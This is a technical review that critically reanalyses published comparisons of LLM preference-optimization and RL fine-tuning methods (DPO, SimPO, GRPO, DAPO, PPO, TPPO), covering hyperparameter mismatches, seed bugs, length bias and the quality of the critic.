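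| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

KTO learns from single responses labeled good or bad, rather than from pairs of responses. SGRPO is a version of GRPO that computes its loss token by token, here without a KL penalty.

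SimPO was the worst of the offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. Nine of the ten pairs among SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO changed order between those sizes, which Li calls a complete inversion of the ranking. The exception was IPO, which stayed ahead of KTO. SGRPO, the best method at 1.5 billion, has no results at the two larger sizes, so the study can't show whether online training would have kept its lead.

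SFT and the preference methods used different training data as well as different losses. SFT imitated the dataset's correct solutions, while the preference pairs came from the model's own attempts. SFT's lead over DPO at 1.5 billion parameters could therefore come from better data.

Using a single program doesn't remove implementation problems either. CISPO, another GRPO variant, scored 0.15% at the smallest size, far below the untrained model. In its log, 73% to 85% of the probability ratios were clipped and the KL divergence was not a valid number. That much clipping suggests a bug or an unsuitable setting in OXRL rather than an inability of CISPO to learn arithmetic.

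### What β means in a length-averaged loss

Li ran DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO with the same β of 0.1. For SimPO, this is a very different choice than for DPO. SimPO's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\right] - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the chosen response should win. There is no reference model. PyTorch's documentation gives the typical range of β as 2.0 to 2.5, and a footnote in *SimPO* (2024) reports that 10 worked better in some settings, such as with Llama 3 Instruct. Li's value was 20 to 100 times smaller, although Li writes that the DPO variants used their published defaults.

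These values are larger than DPO's because SimPO averages over tokens. If two responses have 100 tokens each, averaging divides the difference between their log-probabilities by 100, so SimPO needs a β of 10 to weight that difference as heavily as DPO does with a β of 0.1. In this example, a SimPO β of 0.1 is equivalent to a DPO β of 0.001.

Li set the margin $\gamma$ to 0.5. With a β of 0.1, the chosen response meets this margin only if its average log-probability per token is $0.5/0.1 = 5$ higher than the rejected response's, which makes its tokens about 148 times as probable on (geometric) average. With a β of 2, a difference of 0.25 is enough, which makes them about 1.3 times as probable.

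The loss gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1, which falls as the model separates the two responses. With a margin of 0.5, the weights are:

| Difference in average log-probability | β = 0.1 | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 38% | 1% |
| 1 | 60% | 18% | below 0.1% |
| 5 | 50% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

With larger values of β, pairs contribute less to the gradient once the model ranks them correctly. At 0.1, all pairs keep contributing about equally, and SimPO has no reference model to limit how far the policy moves. The gradient is also multiplied by β, but the Adam optimizer mostly cancels constant factors, so a small β doesn't simply make training slower. In Li's curves for the smallest model, SimPO's validation loss stayed flat during training, which is consistent with this explanation.

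SimPO's poor scores on the smaller models are therefore weak evidence against the method. They are also weak evidence that the ranking inverts with model size, because a properly configured SimPO might have done well at every size.

### Could five seeds have found a better variant?

Li also trained 20 versions of DPO, including the original, on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five seeds each. None was significantly better than the original, which averaged 49.8%. SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%. Li concludes that changes to the loss bring negligible gains and that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO.

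The experiment was too small to support "negligible". Because it made 19 comparisons, Li used a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/19 = 0.0026. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points across seeds. If a variant's scores vary as much, the standard error of the difference is

$$2.27 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 1.44 \text{ points}$$

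With ten runs in total and this threshold, an observed difference has to be about 4.3 standard errors, or 6.2 points, to count as significant. The true difference has to be nearly 8 points for an 80% chance of observing one that large. Li states that the design had an 80% chance of detecting differences of 1.0 point, but at this level of variation that would take about 150 seeds per variant.

Two variants scored well above DPO. ORPO, which adds imitation of the chosen response to a preference loss, led by 4.1 points (p = 0.013), and DPOP led by 3.9 (p = 0.019). One or two results like these could occur by chance in 19 comparisons, so Li's data don't show whether these leads are luck or real gains larger than most papers on DPO variants report.

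The standard deviations are uncertain because of a fault that Li found and disclosed. PyTorch's DistributedSampler sets the order of the training data, but OXRL didn't pass it the seed, so it always used its default of 0. Supervised and offline preference runs with supposedly different seeds were therefore usually identical.

Li fixed the fault and repeated the main comparison at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds per method. The order of the methods stayed the same, but SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7% and DPO's from 51.2% to 49.1%. A single run had overstated SimPO by almost 5 points. At 3 billion parameters, Li could use only one or two seeds, and DPO's two runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

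Li reports that 12 of the 20 variants ended with exactly the same loss for all five seeds. Identical training should have produced identical models, and Li's evaluation always picked the most probable token, so the accuracies should have been identical too. Yet the standard deviation of accuracy is above zero for all 20 variants. Something besides the training seed may have varied, and it is unclear what the significance tests measured.

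### Right answers in the wrong format

The scores in Li's main comparison count an answer only if it appears in the expected format. Li also scored the models with a more flexible method that looks for the answer elsewhere in the response. At 7 billion parameters, this changes the ranking:

| | Strict format | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
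| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |

With flexible scoring, SimPO drops from first to fourth, and the gap between the best and worst methods shrinks from 9.4 points to 4.7. SimPO's score fell even though flexible scoring is more lenient, possibly because flexible scoring picked up the wrong number from responses that contained several.

The effect was even larger at 3 billion parameters. The untrained model scored 10.7% with strict scoring but 62.9% with flexible scoring, so it usually gave the right answer but in the wrong format. SFT and DPO raised the strict score, but in the original runs every method lowered the flexible score, to 44.3% with SFT, 42.9% with DPO and 40.6% with SimPO.

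Formatting also affects Li's estimate that model size adds about 50 points, far more than any choice of algorithm. Part of the gain from 3 to 7 billion parameters arises because the larger model followed the format before any preference training. The smallest model was also tested without worked examples in the prompt, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models were given eight.

SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at 7 billion parameters would be uncertain even with strict scoring. With 1,319 problems, the margin of error for the difference between two such scores is nearly 3 points, treating them as independent. Li also didn't repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs after fixing the seed fault. Those runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, while the main runs on smaller models updated all weights. LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters, so it probably doesn't explain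 the inversion, but Li couldn't test full training at the largest size.

All the training problems came from GSM8K, and the rankings on that benchmark didn't carry over to other tasks. The 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and SGRPO differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K, but on MATH they all scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. That half-point spread on 5,000 problems is well within chance. Averages over three general reasoning benchmarks differed just as little.

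### DPO's score depends on who runs it

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* that DPO and similar methods are most sensitive to the peak learning rate and β. They tried two learning rates and two values of β for each method they trained. The values of β were 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO, and 2 and 10 for losses that average over tokens.

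Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, varied β for DPO on Mistral-7B and measured the results with MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. A β of 0.01 worked relatively well, but the other values gave much lower scores, some below the SFT model's. They warn that 0.01 isn't right for every model, and that changing the configuration often means searching for β again.

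The training curves and validation results in this experiment looked similar for all values of β, even though the MT-Bench scores differed. This is a problem for anyone who tunes by validation loss, as Yuan and colleagues did. DPO's loss also isn't comparable between values of β. If a policy separates the log-ratios of a pair by 3, its loss is 0.55 with a β of 0.1 and 0.68 with a β of 0.01. Choosing the lowest loss can therefore favor one β for reasons unrelated to response quality.

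Liao and colleagues argue from theory that SimPO's margin $\gamma$ matters more than $\beta$, which they say only rescales the gradient. The SimPO example above contradicts this, because the margin is met at a separation of $\gamma/\beta$, and halving $\beta$ changes that separation as much as doubling $\gamma$. They do acknowledge that their own method, which adjusts $\gamma$ automatically, needs a reasonable starting $\beta$.

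Both papers trained the same four starting models on UltraFeedback and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model compares responses with those of a fixed baseline. These are the win rates after a correction for length:

| Starting model | DPO, Yuan and colleagues | SimPO, Yuan and colleagues | DPO, Liao and colleagues | SimPO, Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 22.6% | 27.3% | 15.1% | 21.5% |
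| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 35.1% | 38.4% | 26.8% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 24.3% | 30.7% | 18.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 40.9% | 46.0% | 40.3% | 44.7% |

SimPO beat DPO by 3 to 6 points on all four models within each paper, but DPO's score for the same model differed by up to 8 points between the papers. Comparing DPO's results from Yuan and colleagues with SimPO's from Liao and colleagues would put DPO ahead on three of the four models. Differences in tuning, data details or evaluation software could all contribute to the gap between the papers.

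SimPO's lead over DPO is one of the more durable rankings. Yuan and colleagues found it on three further setups, including a 12-billion-parameter model. But the lead depends partly on correcting for length. Without the correction, DPO was ahead on two of those three setups, though on one by only 0.2 points. All these models have at least 7 billion parameters, so the results don't test Li's claim that SimPO does badly on small models.

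New variants often come with other improvements that the DPO baseline doesn't get. Yuan and colleagues propose HyPO, which ignores the reference model on pairs where that model favors the rejected response. In the main experiments, HyPO also used an extra margin and a better reference model that had already been trained with SimPO. On the two Llama models, it beat standard DPO by an average of 8.9 points. Without the two additions, the lead was 4.7 points, so the new loss accounts for about half of the gain.

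Tuning can also favor a method on one model but not another. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, tried five values of a new setting on Zephyr-7B and reused the best one on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B. This is a reasonable way to save computing time, and it may even have worsened their methods' results on the other two models. But their methods also use ratings of how much better one response is than the other, which ordinary DPO does not use, so their advantage over DPO reflects both a different loss and more information.

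### When the differences blur

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tried to separate the features that distinguish DPO-like methods. Some have a separate SFT stage, while others, such as ORPO and ASFT, combine imitation and preference training in one stage. The one-stage methods did worse at first. Adding an SFT stage and a parameter β, which controls the strength of preference training, raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.46 points and ASFT's by 8.27, and both then matched DPO. DPO's apparent advantage therefore came from the SFT stage and β rather than from its loss.

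After this change, whether a loss was pairwise or pointwise mattered most. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, while a pointwise loss has a separate term for each response. Suppose the chosen response has a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. A pairwise logistic loss is 0.13, because the order is already right by a wide margin. A pointwise logistic loss that pushes chosen responses above zero and rejected ones below it is 1.36. Nearly all of that comes from the rejected response, so training keeps lowering its score.

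KTO, which doesn't use pairs, fits this finding in the two papers that tested it on AlpacaEval 2. It scored below DPO on all four models in both papers, though sometimes by less than a point. The finding may not hold for every task, since KTO scored above DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and below it at 7 billion in Li's math experiments. A later version of the paper from Gorbatovski and colleagues extended the comparison to math reasoning and several language models, again with the same tuning parameter for every method.

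### Four meanings of "the same conditions"

All these studies aimed for fair comparisons, but they held different things equal. Each choice answers a different question:

| What is equal | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Does changing only the loss help, without retuning? | Li |
| Number of trials | Which method does best after a fixed number of attempts? | Spangher and colleagues |
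| Compute | Which method gives the best result for the cost? | none of these studies |
| Quality of tuning | Which method is best when each is at its best? | none of these studies |

Using the same settings for every method is fair only if each setting means the same thing in all of them. The learning rate has roughly the same meaning across methods, though its best value can differ. The meaning of β varies between methods, as SimPO shows, and a method with no reference model or no value function lacks some settings. Using each method's published values avoids the worst mismatches but favors methods that their developers tuned on similar models.

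Giving every method the same number of trials is better, but it favors methods that have few important settings or whose best values lie inside the grid. The number has to be equal because taking the best of many noisy runs inflates the score. Suppose two methods are equally good, no setting makes any difference, and scores vary by 2.3 points from run to run. The best of 4 runs will be about 2.4 points above the true average and the best of 27 about 4.6 points above it, so the method with more trials would appear to win by 2.2 points.

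Methods given the same number of trials can also use very different amounts of compute. At 1.5 billion parameters, one SGRPO run in Li's study took 2.8 GPU-hours and one DPO run took 0.33, so a researcher could have tried eight DPO settings with the compute used for one SGRPO run. Spangher and colleagues describe their 27 combinations as a fixed compute budget, but GRPO sampled 10 to 50 responses per group, so its runs probably used more compute than some of the others. PPO also takes much longer to run than DPO, so equal compute would usually allow many more DPO settings to be tried.

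Comparing each method at its best is closest to what people mean when they ask which algorithm is better. It is also the hardest comparison to carry out, because no finite search can rule out better settings. A best value in the middle of the grid, with worse results on both sides, is somewhat reassuring, but most of the best learning rates in Google's sweep didn't meet that test.

People also find better settings for a method as they gain experience with it. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert recalls that the DPO paper came out in May 2023, but that people took until about the fall to find the data and settings that made it work. A comparison that summer could have underestimated DPO even if it used the best settings then known for every method.

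## Do GRPO and other critic-free methods beat PPO, or only weak versions of it?

In Google's sweep of 17 algorithms, GRPO and plain REINFORCE, which don't use a value function, beat PPO, but the sweep didn't cover most of PPO's settings. An earlier study argued that PPO loses because its design doesn't suit language models.

### The case against the critic

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that RLHF doesn't need PPO's main safeguards. Those safeguards protect policies that start from random weights, which noisy gradients can badly damage. After supervised fine-tuning, a language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible continuations. After the first token, their Llama SFT model gave about 60% of the probability to a single token at each step and over 90% to the top 16 of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

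They tested this in PPO runs on dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Lowering $\lambda$ makes the advantages depend more on the value function's predictions, and reward fell steadily as they lowered it from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Turning off clipping didn't hurt and may have helped slightly. Clipping had affected less than 5% of the loss, partly because they took only two gradient steps per batch and clipping can't act on the first.

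Their third argument is that the reward model scores only whole responses, so a program can treat each response as one action and needs only one baseline for it. Their REINFORCE version uses the running average of past rewards as the baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. If four responses have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has an advantage of 1 and the others each have an advantage of −1/3.

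GPT-4 compared each model's responses with reference responses from the datasets. The table gives the win rates:

| Method | Value function | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | no | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE with running average | no | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | yes | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
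| PPO | yes | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | no | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

The vanilla policy gradient is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and without clipping or the probability ratio. It closes 83% to 90% of the gap between PPO and REINFORCE while still learning a value function, so the value function itself did little harm. Since clipping hardly mattered in the separate test, the most likely cause of PPO's low scores is its $\lambda$, but the appendix on training details doesn't give the value. RLOO scores higher still, but it also uses more samples, generating four responses per prompt at each step.

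The PPO run on Llama appears to have failed. Its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE and 60.6 for RLOO, and the judge had to pick the more helpful response. Reward whitening can shorten responses, as it did in the Pythia reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work, but Ahmadian and colleagues don't investigate why the PPO responses were so short.

The study tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO. That difference probably didn't matter, because the final runs used $10^{-6}$, the lowest rate tried, for every method. The study reports no search over $\lambda$ or the value function's settings for the final comparison. It is good evidence that simple methods work well in RLHF, but weaker evidence that they beat a well-tuned PPO.

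### GRPO's two divisions

GRPO also compares responses to the same prompt. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, its advantage and objective are

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{S_1}{n_1} + \dots + \frac{S_G}{n_G}\right) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

averaged over prompts. Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $S_i$ is the sum of PPO's clipped terms over those tokens, each with $\hat A_i$ as its advantage. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified a bias in each of two divisions: the one by response length and the one by the group's standard deviation. They call the version without them Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right").

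Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's advantage is nearly the same as RLOO's. In the example with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, subtracting the group average gives 0.75 and −0.25, which are three quarters of RLOO's values. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the ratio is always $(G-1)/G$. Much of the difference between RLOO and the original GRPO therefore comes from the two divisions and the clipping.

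### A short and a long wrong answer

Suppose two wrong answers to a prompt both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens while the other has 1,000. Apart from the factor $1/G$, GRPO gives each token a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one, so training discourages each token of the long answer only a tenth as strongly. Among correct answers, the tokens of short ones are encouraged more strongly. On problems that the policy usually gets wrong, GRPO thus favors longer responses even if the extra length doesn't help.

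There are several ways to remove this bias. Suppose the group also contains two correct answers of 200 and 300 tokens, for a total of 1,600 tokens. The weights, ignoring the advantages, are:

| Averaging rule | Token in the 100-token answer | Token in the 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Over each response, then over responses (GRPO) | 1/400 | 1/4,000 |
| Over all tokens in the group (DAPO) | 1/1,600 | 1/1,600 |
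| Division by a constant, here 1,000 (Dr. GRPO) | 1/4,000 | 1/4,000 |

Averaging over the group's tokens gives every token in the responses to one prompt the same weight, but that weight still varies between prompts with the total length of their responses. If another prompt's four responses total 16,000 tokens, each token has a weight of only 1/16,000. Only dividing by the constant removes this effect entirely.

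Changing the divisor also changes the scale of the loss. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates that removing the division by length makes the loss about 1,000 to 30,000 times larger, which is why Dr. GRPO's code divides by a constant instead. The Adam optimizer cancels most of a constant factor, but a fixed limit on the gradient norm stays the same when the loss is rescaled. Changing the averaging rule may therefore also change how often gradients exceed that limit and are clipped.

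### An easy and a hard prompt

With rewards of 1 and 0, the group's standard deviation is largest when half the responses are correct. For groups of eight:

| Correct responses | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct response, before and after division | Advantage of a wrong response, before and after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 (hard) | 0.33 | 0.875 → 2.65 | −0.125 → −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 → 1.00 | −0.50 → −1.00 |
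| 7 of 8 (easy) | 0.33 | 0.125 → 0.38 | −0.875 → −2.65 |

The division gives the one unusual response in the hard or easy group a very large advantage. *What Broke & Why* concludes that GRPO gives the most weight to nearly decided prompts and very little to evenly split ones. That is true of individual responses but not of whole prompts. The absolute values of the eight advantages still add up to more for the evenly split group, at 8.0 compared with 5.3. Without the division, the totals are 4.0 and 1.75, so the division raises the influence of the hard or easy prompt from 44% to 66% of the evenly split prompt's.

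With large groups, the division makes the policy maximize $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$, apart from clipping, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains on the basis of earlier work. Raising a success rate from 1% to 2%, or from 98% to 99%, increases this objective about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. Whether this counts as a bias depends on the goal. Someone who wants the highest average success rate should avoid the division, while someone who cares most about rare successes on hard problems might welcome the extra weight on low success rates, but not on high ones.

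### Did PPO programs have the same length bias?

Liu and colleagues also examined five open-source PPO implementations (trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero). They report that all five divide the loss by response length, although the PPO objective sums over tokens. They suspect that programmers kept this habit from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

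Lambert's textbook and *Tricks or Traps?* by Liu and colleagues (a different team) support the finding, since both include the average over tokens in PPO's objective. But the size of the bias depends on how a program takes the average. Averaging over all tokens in a minibatch at once gives each token equal weight within that minibatch, whereas averaging within each response first reproduces GRPO's bias in full. The two methods are the same when each minibatch contains one response.

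A comparison of PPO and GRPO in one of these libraries may therefore have the length bias in both methods. Comparing Dr. GRPO with PPO in the same library would count the correction as an advantage of the critic-free method, although PPO could use it too. The bias could also explain why responses grew longer when SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO, which many researchers had taken as a sign of better reasoning.

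Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses got longer with both methods as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward's growth had slowed, while with Dr. GRPO they leveled off. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter, and its accuracy was about the same. The experiment removed the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation of rewards together, but one would expect removing the division by length to shorten wrong answers.

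The same paper found that the prompt template can make a training method look far better than it is. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five math benchmarks with no template and 7.9% with the template from DeepSeek's R1 work. Given a suitable set of questions, training raised the average to about 40% with or without the template, a gain of about 7 points without it and 32 with it.

### How DAPO went from 30 to 50

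GRPO has weak versions too. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, trained Qwen2.5-32B with ordinary GRPO and scored 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for its own reinforcement learning on the same base model. They suspected that the DeepSeek paper had left out critical training details. Their own recipe, DAPO, added five changes one after another:

| Version | AIME 2024 | Change |
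|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% | |
| + ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36% | +6 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38% | +2 |
| + gradual penalty for overlong responses | 41% | +3 |
| + average over tokens | 42% | +1 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% | +8 |

Dynamic sampling replaces prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong. Every response to such a prompt has an advantage of zero, so if these prompts make up 40% of a 512-prompt batch, only 307 prompts affect the policy. Replacing them requires more sampling, but Yu and colleagues report that overall training time hardly changed.

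DAPO helps rare tokens by raising the upper clipping limit from the usual 0.2 to 0.28, while leaving the lower one at 0.2. With a limit of 0.2, PPO stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen from 0.010 to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit.

The gain credited to each change depends on the order in which the changes were added, as with Xu and colleagues' improvements to PPO. Dynamic sampling might have added less than 8 points if it had come first. Each score averages 32 attempts at the test, which reduces noise in measuring a finished model but doesn't show how much results would vary if training were repeated. The total gain of 20 points is still large, and most of it came from changes to the handling of data and overlong responses rather than changes to GRPO's formula.

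### Two techniques against five

*Tricks or Traps?* tested such techniques separately in one program. It used PPO's clipped loss without a value function to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, in both base and aligned versions (the aligned ones had already had further training after pretraining). The training sets contained 5,000 easy, medium or hard math problems.

Several techniques helped only in some settings. Averaging the loss over tokens worked better on base models, while GRPO's average over responses worked better on aligned ones. Raising the upper clipping limit helped aligned models but did little for base models and sometimes hurt them. Ignoring overlong responses helped with a limit of 8,000 tokens but helped little at 20,000.

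The result for the clipping limit seems to conflict with DAPO's 2-point gain on a base model, but the number of updates could explain the difference. DAPO made 16 updates per round of sampling, which gives the probability ratios time to change. The *Tricks or Traps?* program apparently made one, and clipping affected only about 0.3% of its base-model updates, so the upper limit couldn't matter much there.

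The study then combined two techniques into a method called Lite PPO. The method averages the loss over tokens, and it computes advantages by subtracting each group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group. On the base models, Lite PPO outperformed both GRPO and DAPO, which uses more techniques.

Lite PPO's success suggests that some of DAPO's techniques are unnecessary or harmful on these models. Despite its name, Lite PPO has no value function, so its results don't show whether PPO needs one. The published configuration lists a single seed, and all the models come from the Qwen3 family, so the ranking may not hold for other seeds or model families.

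### Higher ceilings and faster training

A short experiment can favor the wrong method if another one learns more slowly but ends higher. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to separate the two effects with over 400,000 GPU-hours of training. They fitted this curve to the success rate $R$ on held-out math problems after compute $C$:

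$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting success rate and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose two methods start at 0.20 and both have $B = 1$. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.60 but needs 3,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the first leads 0.35 to 0.30. After 20,000, the second leads 0.55 to 0.49.

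Khatri and colleagues started from a GRPO-like program for an 8-billion-parameter model and varied its parts:

| Choice | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Loss: CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO's | higher ceiling |
| Higher numerical precision in the output layer | ceiling raised from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Advantage normalization by group, by batch or not at all | little difference |
| Sampling continuously while training | faster training, similar ceiling |

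GSPO computes one probability ratio for a whole response instead of one per token. CISPO limits the weight that the ratio gives to a token but always keeps the token's gradient, which PPO's clipping can remove. CISPO's strong performance here makes it even more likely that its near-zero score in Li's study came from a bug or a bad setting.

The results for advantage normalization agree with those in *Magistral*, so GRPO's difficulty bias may matter little in a long training run, at least on problem sets like these. The evidence on averaging is less clear. Khatri and colleagues list it among the choices that mainly affect speed, but they adopted DAPO's rule, which gives each prompt equal weight, because it reached the highest ceiling.

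The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that larger batches and longer responses raised the performance ceiling but slowed early progress. Small experiments may therefore favor settings that turn out worse with more compute. The ceilings are extrapolations, and runs in the first round of tests lasted only about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. None of the four published recipes in the main comparison uses a value function, so the study can't show how high PPO's ceiling is.

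### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

The gain from higher precision was as large as many gains that papers credit to a new algorithm. Higher precision helps by reducing a mismatch between sampling and training. Large training systems usually generate responses with fast sampling software and update the policy with separate training software. The two programs do the same calculation in different ways, so they assign slightly different probabilities to a token even when their weights are identical.

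In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the representable values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the sampler rounds a token's logit to 20.000 and the trainer rounds it to 20.125, the ratio between the token's probabilities can be as high as $e^{0.125} \approx 1.13$ before any training. That is more than halfway from 1 to a clipping limit of 1.2. Dropout causes a similar error but is easy to switch off, whereas programmers have to look for this mismatch to remove it.

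The mismatch can make one algorithm look better than another. Suppose two losses would work equally well with exact probabilities, but one drops every token whose ratio is out of range and the other only limits its weight. With inexact probabilities, only the first loses useful gradients. Khatri and colleagues apparently ran their first comparison of losses before adding the precision fix, so some of CISPO's lead over DAPO's loss could have come from tolerating the mismatch better. Recomputing the old probabilities with the training software avoids false ratios on the first step, but it doesn't correct for the samples having come from a slightly different distribution.

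### GRPO, GSPO and DAPO on aircraft images

Many settings can change along with the name of the algorithm. Gupta, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *TriCLE*, compared GRPO, GSPO and DAPO by training a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model to classify aircraft. They write that they kept the reward function and other conditions the same to isolate the effect of the method. Their table of settings shows otherwise:

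| | GRPO | GSPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient | about 0.04 | 0 | about 0.04 |
| Clipping range, lower and upper | about 0.2, about 0.2 | 0.0003, 0.0004 | 0.2, 0.28 |
| Extra penalty for long responses | no | no | yes |
| Accuracy on validation images | 85.8% | 88.3% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy on 100 test images | 67% | 78% | 67% |

GSPO needs a different clipping range because its ratio covers the whole response, but it could have used the same KL coefficient. The untrained model scored 74% on the test images, so GRPO and DAPO apparently made it worse. With 100 images, the margin of error for GSPO's 11-point lead is about 12 points.

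GRPO and DAPO also have identical test results on all four reported measures, including two F1 scores given to three decimals, even though their validation accuracies differ by almost 11 points. Gupta and colleagues say the two methods converged to the same performance, but the results would also match if the evaluation had loaded the same model twice. The paper describes DAPO in one place as a loss on preference pairs and in another as a variant of GRPO. The comparison therefore gives little reason to prefer GSPO.

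### Repairing the critic instead of removing it

The strongest defense of PPO is that its critic usually works badly in long reasoning tasks, and that fixing the critic changes how PPO compares with critic-free methods. Two 2025 papers, *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* and *VAPO*, took this approach by changing how the critic is initialized and how PPO estimates advantages.

Both choices matter more for long responses. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight of a prediction error halves about every 14 tokens. An error at the end of a 50-token summary keeps 8% of its weight at the first token, but over 1,000 tokens it loses almost all of it. The advantages of early tokens in a long solution then depend almost entirely on changes in the value function's predictions. If the value function starts as a copy of a reward model, its predictions in the middle of a response may be meaningless,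 as in the Pythia example. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 for the policy avoids this decay, because each advantage is then the final reward minus the current prediction.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, measured how well a standard critic predicts whether a partial response will lead to a correct answer. They stopped responses at nine points, generated 128 continuations from each point, and used the share of correct answers as the true value. After a false statement in one response that there were no other solutions, the true value fell by 0.99, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.04. Over many responses, the critic predicted the direction of change correctly 50% of the time early in training and 46% at the end, no better than chance.

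In their method, TPPO, the critic outputs a number at every token, and a sigmoid turns the sum of the numbers so far into a predicted probability of success. If the first three outputs are 0, 1 and −3, the predictions are 0.50, 0.73 and 0.12, and the drop at the end comes entirely from the critic's output at the third token. TPPO also trains the critic with a cross-entropy loss instead of the usual squared error.

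The methods in the table were all trained on about 30,000 math problems, with eight responses per prompt. VAPO and SPPO are other attempts to repair PPO. SPPO treats the whole response as a single action but keeps a learned value function.

| | 4B, math | 4B, other reasoning | 8B, math | 8B, other reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.4% | 65.6% | 38.5% | 65.2% |
| PPO | 34.6% | 62.8% | 37.5% | 67.6% |
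| VAPO | 32.0% | 62.7% | 37.6% | 66.7% |
| SPPO | 35.6% | 64.5% | 38.0% | 67.8% |
| TPPO | 41.6% | 66.9% | 45.9% | 69.7% |

GRPO beats PPO by about 1 point on math with both models, and each wins once on the other tests. The small gap makes sense if PPO's critic can't tell good steps from bad ones, because it then offers little more than the average reward that GRPO uses. TPPO beats GRPO by 6.2 and 7.4 points on math, which suggests that a better critic can help.

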